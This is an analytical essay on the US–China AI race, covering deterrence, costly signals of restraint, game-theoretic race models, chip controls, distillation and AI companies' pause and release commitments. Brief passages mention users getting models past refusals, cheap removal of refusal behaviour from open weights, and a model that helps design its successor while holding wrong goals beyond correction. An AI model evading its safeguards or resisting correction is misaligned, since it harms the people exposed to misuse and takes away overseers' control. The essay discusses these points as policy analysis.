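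Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that it could not, because no government could test a disarming strike in advance or be sure of stopping every missile. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think-tank IAPS, suggests that dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence. A follower that expects to keep its deterrent is under less pressure to act immediately.

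Governments act on what they believe, though, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that a government might attack because it fears a rival is about to achieve a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely, although he also understands why people would think it crazy not to tell them.

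Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in ability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere long before the leader gained such an advantage. But a sudden jump might also take rivals by surprise. A follower will therefore turn to sabotage only if it sees the danger early enough to act, yet believes it cannot catch up by ordinary means.

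The estimates also partly concern different events. The RAND researchers ask about war and military attack, while Hendrycks and his colleagues include quiet cyberattacks, which a government might be much more willing to risk. Both could be right if sabotage became common and war stayed rare, but sabotage could lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of war, mainly because neither side could trust a deal made beforehand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it more likely that a crisis over Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips, turns into a war.

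Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: protecting the programme, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour the first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want to make the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Reassurance has had less attention, perhaps because it seems so hard.

### What a promise has to overcome

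Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if it could do so easily. They argue that governments should consider this alongside other ways to avoid a preventive war, but do not claim it is the best one. The United States would be acting in its own interest, giving up the ability to crush its adversaries in return for a lower risk of being attacked.

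They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. They call the first the power-shift problem. A penalty that would worry the United States today might mean little to it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its behaviour today is also poor evidence of how it would act then, because it now has to consider how other countries might respond.

The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A president's aims may shift once domination is within reach, or a new president may want different things from the old one. For example, Barack Obama's government agreed with Iran in 2015 to limit Iran's nuclear programme, and Donald Trump abandoned the agreement in May 2018.

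### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can claim to mean no harm, so political scientists look for signals that require a sacrifice. Patell and Guest use a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek, which classifies these signals by when the leader makes the sacrifice and whether its later behaviour affects how much it gives up.

A sunk cost is one the leader pays now and never gets back, such as the expense of moving troops to a border. An instalment cost comes later but is equally unavoidable, like the upkeep of a foreign base. A leader ties its hands when it makes breaking its word costly, for example by making a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. A reducible cost is one the leader pays now but can recover. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, whose protection offsets its cost if there is a war. A leader trying to show restraint would need the opposite, a cost it recovers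 by keeping the peace.

Patell and Guest's appendices contain a game that shows how these signals differ. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained leader gains nothing from domination. The leader sends a signal, and the follower then decides whether to attack. If the follower waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. To illustrate their game with invented numbers, suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war now, and that under domination an aggressive leader would gain 100 and the follower would lose 200.

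Suppose the leader tries to prove its good intentions by spending money it can never recover. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from domination later, so it can match any sum a restrained leader would pay. The money is gone whether or not the leader keeps its promise, so spending it does not change what the leader does next.

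Now suppose the leader faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. An aggressive leader gains 100 by dominating the follower, so a penalty of at least 100 makes it hold back. A restrained leader loses nothing by accepting the same penalty, because it expects to keep its word. The follower can therefore rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faces. A recoverable deposit works the same way.

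| Signal | When the leader pays | Amount that would stop an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | None |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | 100 or more |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | 100 or more |

The power-shift problem affects the last column. If AI raised the value of domination from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 100 would become far too small. Embarrassment is an especially weak penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

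The type-shift problem affects the follower's decision to wait. Let *p* be the chance that a leader who seems restrained today will turn out to be aggressive, and that the penalty will then fail to stop it. Waiting costs the follower 200*p* on average, and war costs it 20, so it should wait only if

*p* ≤ 20 ÷ 200 = 10 per cent.

That is a demanding standard for a promise that has to hold through several elections. However, the follower in this game is certain that the leader will be able to dominate it, and Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so. The chance that the United States could dominate China is then 25 per cent. China should wait as long as it sees no more than a 40 per cent chance that the United States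 would dominate it if able to, and modest reassurance might be enough to persuade it of that.

Reassurance is harder when the follower can sabotage the leader with little harm to itself. If a cyberattack would leave China worse off by 5 instead of 20 and work just as well as a war, the 40 per cent threshold falls to 10 per cent. Resilience has the opposite effect. If an attack would remove only half of the danger, each threshold doubles. A leader that protects its data centres therefore needs less trust from the follower, provided that the follower does not take the protection as a sign that the leader is planning to dominate.

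### Removing the ability to dominate

A leader could avoid the problem of penalties by making domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that could not disable another country's defences, or systems that could but would refuse to, whoever gave the order.

Nobody knows how to make an AI model reliably refuse prohibited uses. Users regularly get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The United States would also have to show that it had no secret system without the restriction, which could require monitoring a large share of the country's computing power.

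Even a perfectly obedient system might accidentally help create a weapon, because research in materials or biology can have unforeseen military uses. It might also help design its successor, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this would itself be dangerous. Developers who could make a rule permanent could do the same with a bad rule, and they might be unable to correct a system that had learned the wrong goals.

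The Bush–Groves plan of 1945, to store bomb material as metal bars, was a much weaker guarantee of this kind. The United States could have reversed it, but doing so would have taken time, and a rival that is behind may value even that much warning.

### What the United States could do now

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals require no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, declare that it will not use AI-derived weapons to strike first, and give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes. The secretary of defense can currently restrict information about the most sensitive programmes to a few senior members of Congress and staff.

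Congress could also demand a larger say before the president uses force. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval must report within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But governments have avoided these limits. Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities", and Trump's government held that it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A stricter law could have gaps too. A 2014 bill would have covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI attack that involved no soldiers and ended within an hour.

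These checks would make a sudden attack somewhat less likely. China could read the laws for itself but could not see whether officials were secretly breaking them. Announcing new rules for AI weapons might also suggest that the United States was close to having such weapons.

The government could also ask AI companies to write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. Companies already write these documents, so this could begin at once. On its own it would be a weak signal, because a company can change the text or train an exception into a model for the armed forces. Patell and Guest suggest auditing any model that lacks the rules and having a public procedure for changing them. The rule might then give China some warning, since China would have reason to worry if the United States removed it. For the rule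 to provide more than a warning, models would have to follow their specifications under any pressure, and outsiders would have to be able to confirm that they did.

### Proposals that depend on new technology

Chips that enforce rules about which systems they can train or run could offer stronger assurance. This idea is known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Its developers estimated in 2025 that the technology might need several years of work. It also would not solve the problem that useful research can have military applications.

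Escrow needs less new technology. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise, much as medieval rulers sent their sons to live at a rival's court. The drawback of using money is that the United States would be free to attack once it had its deposit back, and by then the sum might seem trivial anyway. Patell and Guest prefer chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in another country and use them remotely for as long as it liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

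That would give the follower a real hostage, whose value might rise with the value of AI. The difficulty is mostly political. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and few presidents would put that much of the country's computing power beyond its control. The host would need to resist American pressure, notice an attack quickly and act before American forces recovered the chips. China would also have to believe that the United States had not kept enough chips at home to do without those abroad.

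Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack are further off. Each would have to detect a real attack, even though its owner would want to fake one and its enemy would want to hide one. A weapon that doesn't work inside certain borders is easier to imagine, because it only has to detect its own location. In either case, the United States would have to put most of its arsenal under such limits, or China would worry about the rest.

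A related proposal would automatically shut down important American systems if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The sanctions returned in September 2025. But the mechanism was aimed at Iran, the weaker party, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018.

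Patell and Guest accept that none of these measures would satisfy an adversary that was sure the United States wanted to dominate it and would soon be able to, but they hope that several together might satisfy one that was unsure. That seems reasonable, but the measures available now mostly address American intentions, which can change, while those that would limit American power require technology or a degree of political will that does not yet exist.

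### American self-restraint after 1945

The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States has solved a similar problem. In *After Victory* (2001), he compares the settlements that followed major wars. A country that emerges much stronger than the rest knows its advantage will fade, so it has reason to turn some of that advantage into rules that will outlast it. It accepts limits on its own power, and weaker countries accept its leadership because they no longer fear it will dominate or abandon them.

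After 1945 the United States used the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and later NATO to reassure its partners that it would not abuse its lead. These institutions gave the partners regular opportunities to influence American policy, and the open American political system let them see much of how Washington made decisions. Once governments and armies had organised themselves around these institutions, leaving would have been hard for everyone, including the United States. Patell and Guest would call this "tying hands".

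The American promise not to abuse its lead did little to reassure the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates helped negotiate the International Monetary Fund in 1944, but their country never joined. In September 1946 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported that the United States was seeking world supremacy. Stalin rejected the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe, in July 1947 and made Czechoslovakia reject it too. NATO was an alliance against the Soviet Union, so a firmer American commitment to its members made Moscow less secure.

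Ikenberry treats the order among Western countries as separate from the containment of the Soviet Union, so this objection limits his theory without refuting it. Critics such as Randall Schweller go further and doubt that American self-restraint held the West together, since fear of the Soviet Union gave Western countries reason enough to cooperate. NATO's survival after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 counts in Ikenberry's favour. But even if he is right about the allies, they were easier to reassure than Stalin, because they wanted American protection and had much less to fear from American power. An American-led club for AI would probably reassure Britain and Japan more than it would reassure China.

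The atomic bomb stayed largely outside this bargain. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent. Senator Vandenberg and others were appalled when they learned of the promise in 1947, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto in return for a limited exchange of information. When NATO was founded the following year, no ally had a formal right to stop the United States from using the bomb.

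## Slowing down: how much safety a lead can buy

A leader could keep every promise it makes to its rivals and still build something that harms them and itself. It can use part of its lead to slow down and reduce that risk.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in a passage quoted by Qian that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By that rule, a six-month lead allows a slowdown of six months at most. The rule holds if Chinese companies would advance just as fast with nobody ahead of them. If they depend on copying, the same lead can allow a longer slowdown.

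### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Let *L* be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. Let *a* be the leader's speed during the slowdown and *b* the follower's, both as fractions of that pace. As long as *b* is larger than *a*, the follower catches up after

*L* ÷ (*b* − *a*) months.

For a lead of six months, this gives the following times.

| Leader's speed | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed |
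|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | Never |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | Never, and the lead grows |

If the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, a follower moving at half the leader's speed will need twelve months to reach the leader's current level. In scaling01's terms, the backward-looking gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is twelve.

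Twelve months is probably too generous, because a follower could keep learning from the models the leader had already released. If it moved at full speed until it had closed half the gap, and at half speed after that, it would catch up in nine months. A cautious leader would restart before then, and if it wanted to keep a two-month lead, it could pause for only five months.

Whether the leader can regain its lead after the restart depends on where the lead came from. A simple head start is gone once the leader has used it up, but a lead that comes from having more chips can grow back because the leader will again progress faster than the follower.

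### How a race sets the level of safety

This arithmetic treats the follower's speed as fixed, but a follower can choose to go faster by taking more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams.

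Suppose there are two teams, each knows how able the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore holds back only if

*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.8, while doubling the hostility instead lowers it to 0.2. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

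Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that information about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two completely hostile teams have abilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 0.6 wide. If nobody knows either team's ability, both teams choose a safety level of 0.3. If everyone knows both, the safety level equals the gap between them, which averages 0.2. Teams cut their precautions to almost nothing when they know their abilities are nearly equal. Without that information, a team cannot tell whether a cut would change who wins.

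In the model, precautions always work, each team chooses its level of precaution only once, and there is a single finish line. The model also leaves out agreements, which usually need more information.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines this race with a model of economic growth. Each extra unit of AI use makes people richer but adds about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The leader increases its AI use until the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to race, which eventually happens because rich people have less reason to risk their lives for more money. If the lead is 3.6 units and the loser ends up with 30 per cent less than the winner, the leader can choose the level of AI use that a benevolent planner would choose, and the chance of survival is 67 per cent. By Currie's formula, that chance falls to about 25 per cent with half the lead and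 about 3 per cent with a quarter of it.

Currie warns that the units have no clear meaning outside the model, so nobody can convert 3.6 into months. The planner is willing to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, which shows how much the result depends on the value the model puts on growth. But it is plausible that, as in the model, a small addition to a lead does little good when the lead is tiny and may do a lot when it is moderate.

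### When a follower is most dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a longer lead can sometimes reduce safety, which never happens in the previous two models. In its model, two states gather technical knowledge over many periods, partly by luck, so the follower may overtake the leader. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it chooses between a powerful version and a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win a lasting advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

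If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very far behind, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a very hostile follower that is fairly close will gamble on a version it barely understands, because it has no other chance of winning. In that case catching up reduces the danger, because the follower can then compete without gambling. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner a little way back may see cheating as the only way to win.

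This is a problem for a leader that wants to slow down for safety, because a follower that was too far behind to gamble may get close enough to try. Against a very hostile rival, giving up most of a lead could be more dangerous than giving up none or all of it.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can increase the danger. Suppose a state can deploy a weak system with a 2 per cent risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 10 per cent risk, and chooses the weak one. If research cuts the risk of the powerful system to 5 per cent, the state may switch to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 5 per cent. Such a switch is less likely between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the powerful system anyway, but hostility itself never reduces the risk in the model.

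### Companies that start level

In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) looks at two companies, neither of which is ahead. Each works on a model that gets better and safer with time, though ever more slowly, and decides when to release it. Waiting postpones income, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. Neither company pays for the harm that an unfinished model does to other people.

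An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure to release early is. Suppose a model gets 63 per cent of the way to its maximum quality in a year, and income a year from now is worth about a fifth less than income today. A company with no competitor would release after 19 months. With a competitor, the first release comes after about six months if being first brings 60 per cent of the market, and after about two and a half months if it brings 75 per cent. Qi has both companies release at that moment. But under the paper's own payoffs, either company would do better to let the other release first and then take its time, so those payoffs imply one early release and one late one.

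Qi finds, surprisingly, that a compulsory waiting period makes things worse. A company must declare its model finished and then wait without improving it, so companies declare earlier. In the example, a three-month wait doesn't change when the first model comes out, but lowers its quality from 41 to 24 per cent of the maximum. If companies could keep fixing faults while they waited, the loss of quality would be smaller or disappear. A minimum safety standard avoids the problem because a model whose company stopped work early would not meet it.

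A voluntary promise to wait can also hold in Qi's model, as long as each company can see whether the other has broken it. So information about rivals' conduct can make a race safer, even though Armstrong and his colleagues found that information about rivals' ability makes it more dangerous.

### What Chinese laboratories would lose

None of these models includes a follower that learns from the leader. In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to estimate how much Chinese laboratories rely on drafting and how they would be affected if American companies slowed down. It puts them six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The second figure starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 13-month gap, which distillation cuts in half, and adds a little for other kinds of drafting.

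ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could make up for having fewer chips by using them more cleverly, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

ChinaTalk then considers limits on what American companies put into research, such as caps on computing power or on the use of AI to automate the work. It says these would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

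The institute's figures give a rough idea of how much of their lead American laboratories would lose by giving up chips. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each halving of that power takes away three and a quarter months. Suppose the laboratories gave up half their chips. If followers always won back six and a half months by drafting, the American lead would shrink from six and a half months to about three. If followers always won back half of the advantage, the lead would shrink to about five. Giving up three quarters of the chips would eliminate the lead in the first case and halve it in the second. The second assumption seems more realistic for large cuts, since followers have less to learn from a leader that is barely ahead.

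ChinaTalk reaches a different conclusion about a rule that lets companies keep building models but makes them hold back new ones for longer safety tests. It expects the true gap between the two countries' best models to remain, and perhaps widen. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold each model for six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh material. Customers might think China had caught up, because American companies would be selling older models while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs quickly. American companies would lose revenue, but ChinaTalk does not think all of it would go to Chinese companies.

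Delaying a model's release gives outsiders more time to prepare for misuse. It does much less to reduce danger inside the company, where the new model may already be helping to design its successor, so ChinaTalk does not count it as slowing AI development. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would want limits on research, which use up more of the lead. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two, so that delayed releases win back some of the lead lost to the limits.

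### Whether China would overtake

If Chinese laboratories do not need American models, they will hardly slow down when American companies do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a follower a quick start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture rather than distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has an obvious reason to say this, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have a reason to blame copying.

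Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to treating distillation as something all Chinese laboratories do, because the accusations concerned three laboratories out of many. Anthropic's September report named five laboratories. ByteDance does not let its AI division copy other companies' models, so it might keep most of its speed if no new American models were available. A leader considering a slowdown should therefore measure its lead over the fastest laboratory that can progress without copying.

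On the other side, Hindustan Times reports a comparison with a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Saif Khan, an AI policy analyst, told the paper that without distillation the gap could almost double. Khan also writes for the Institute for Progress, so this is not independent support for ChinaTalk. *America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States could slow the whole world by itself, but admits that this is speculation with little evidence. It suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones, which nobody has yet done well.

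Kyle Chan told VOA that losing access to American models would mainly affect the updates Chinese laboratories make between major releases, because these rely on the later stages of training. Major releases depend more on chips because they need a large first stage of training. If he is right, access to American models matters most during a pause of a few months, and chips matter most during a pause of a year or more.

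Some estimates suggest that the United States has too small a lead to slow down for long. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three, despite export controls. Even if the follower moved at half speed, a leader two and a half months ahead could pause for at most five months before being caught. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell to 6 per cent from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, but a percentage does not show how long catching up would take. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) took DeepSeek's V4 as a sign that China may gradually be winning, based partly on DeepSeek's own tests, but American government testers put the same model about eight months behind.

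China could also pool its chips, which would be more serious. In a scenario by AI Futures Project, China has 15 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and puts two thirds of it into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The American project has at most twice as much computing power as the Chinese one, instead of 16 times. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that advantage gives a lead of about three months, before accounting for any drafting. The scenario assumes that the United States continues to enforce its chip controls badly.

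The controls have since become stricter, and the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these companies rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad, and a third of what they can use to train their most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to computing power. Losing a third of the usable chips would set Chinese laboratories back about two months in capability at the institute's rate.

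The rule seems to be having an effect. VOA reports that Zhipu's next major model has slipped from November, perhaps into 2027. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. But enforcement is uncertain, and Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* mentions likely ways around the rule, such as renting computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan and using chips stockpiled in Hong Kong.

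In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst, however, thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy American chips. Qian points out that China's large electricity supply, which people often cite as an advantage, cannot make up for missing chips.

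Over several years, however, China's own chips could improve a lot. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the speed at which Chinese AI chips move data to and from memory has grown by 24 per cent a year, against 13 per cent for foreign chips, though export controls on memory may slow this growth. An American slowdown in model-building would not slow Chinese chip factories. There is therefore a fairly good case that China would lose speed during a pause of some months, but a much weaker one if the pause lasted until the 2030s.

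Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, is more optimistic about how long the United States can keep its lead. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which China would need years to match, rather than being a few months ahead in research. The United States could therefore cap the computing power its laboratories spend on research while continuing to use AI throughout the economy. This works only if the country keeps its advantage in chips while the cap lasts.

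### Slow now or save the lead

People who agree that a developer can use a lead to improve safety still disagree about when it should slow down. The argument for slowing down later is that a careful company that stops today may be far behind when truly dangerous systems arrive, and its precautions will then matter little. Safety work on those systems may also be more useful than work on today's weaker ones, especially if AI can do much of it by then.

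Fist, Khan and colleagues broadly take this view in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want the government to define in advance how much automation of AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. In the meantime, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead over China, as Anthropic does. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, even if companies crossed the threshold.

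The argument for slowing early is that a saved lead may never get used. If a month of safety work at the dangerous stage is worth three months now, saving the lead is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will still have it then, recognise the moment, and act. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which means that no lead is ever large enough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument against using any of the lead to slow down.

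Slowing early could also change what other governments do. A leader that accepts a real loss shows that it takes the danger seriously, which is hard to show while racing ahead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with American rules and then trying to extend them into an international agreement. They expect American rules to slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal.

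So far Beijing has not been receptive. After Amodei called for companies to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily described the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A leader that slows down today should therefore not count on China to follow, and has to judge the slowdown by how fast Chinese laboratories could advance on their own.

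AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends giving up the lead altogether. In its scenario, governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. If either side breaks the agreement, the other can destroy its computing power. This removes the risk of using up a lead too soon, but the whole plan depends on an agreement that neither government has come close to making.

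### What the extra time would produce

Extra time is useful only if people know how to use it to reduce risk. In the invented example at the start, a year of work halved the risk of an accident, and a leader that expected to lose its lead did better to wait if the initial risk was above about 18 per cent. If the same year cut the risk by only a fifth, the threshold would rise to about 36 per cent, and if it did not cut the risk at all, waiting would never be worth it.

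One reason to expect less than a halving is that researchers do not know how to make a very capable system reliably do what people want, so they cannot promise that another six months will be enough. Some faults may also appear only in models more capable than any that exist during the pause. A company might use the time to improve its products, or respond to a partial success by building something riskier, as states do in Stafford and colleagues' model. A leader can reduce these problems by deciding beforehand what it wants to learn from the delay and which results would allow it to continue.

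Another difficulty is that if companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they can resume with a much larger training run than the one they put off. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips during a year's pause. At the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, it could recover about three months of progress in a single jump. The pause would still have gained nine months, but researchers would have fewer intermediate models in which to notice a problem before it became serious.

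The jump might be smaller in practice, because engineers learn how to run very large training jobs partly by running slightly smaller ones. But Parrack's proposal depends on keeping the chips, because they protect the United States if China does not slow down. Keeping them also makes the pause easy to abandon. A cap that rose in steps after the pause would prevent a sudden jump, but the leader would have to respect it with its rivals closer behind than before.

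## When the lead belongs to a company

American AI leads Chinese AI by seven or eight months, but that lead does not belong to any single company. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses can therefore lose its lead at home long before a Chinese laboratory catches up.

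Money also matters more to a company than to a government. Truman did not have to sell atomic bombs to fund more of them, but an AI company pays for training runs with revenue and investors' capital, and its customers can switch to another model fairly easily. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. According to *AI Roundup 147*, he delayed work on advertising and shopping tools so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

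A company that pauses can't make its competitors pause too, and they may use the time to win its customers, investors and best researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if every company thinks a general slowdown would be safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

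### Promises with conditions

Companies have tried to avoid this dilemma by promising restraint only in certain circumstances. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

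A leader that could rely on such a promise could slow down without fearing its nearest rival. But the promise binds only a company that has fallen behind, and that company decides whether the other project is close enough and careful enough. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, although *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) finds that Altman's newer statement of principles is less about AGI and more about power.

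Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, made a stricter promise to hold back models whose dangers exceeded the company's safeguards. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define each level before any of its models reached the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released a model at the third level in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. The company had dropped a promise to also define the warning signs.

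In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and gave up its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. There is a good argument for this condition, since a company that pauses when level with its rivals may lose its influence without making the world's most capable models any safer. But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition will rarely be met. Anthropic also decides for itself which leads are significant.

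Another kind of promise depends on what competitors do. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic made a pledge of this kind in June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

The arithmetic supports some of that scepticism. If a company has four competitors near the frontier, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent. If the competitors have made the same conditional pledge, their decisions depend on one another, and every company can keep its word while waiting for the others to slow down first.

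OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, by contrast, allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Even so, the least careful company near the frontier can give the others a reason to lower their standards.

### Releasing a model to a few users

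A company can also finish a model and let only some people use it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. It concludes that people should demand evidence for new warnings.

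Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview first to selected partners, and in this case there was some evidence, a surge of repairs to Firefox. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He later said on X, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

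In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced requests about breaking into computers, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Restricting only these capabilities costs OpenAI less than withholding the whole model, because it can still sell everything else Astra does. But the restriction works only as long as users can't get around the refusals.

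Sometimes the government imposed the limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers because officials had found similar capabilities in that model. Neither company had to trust the other to hold back, because the government could restrict both.

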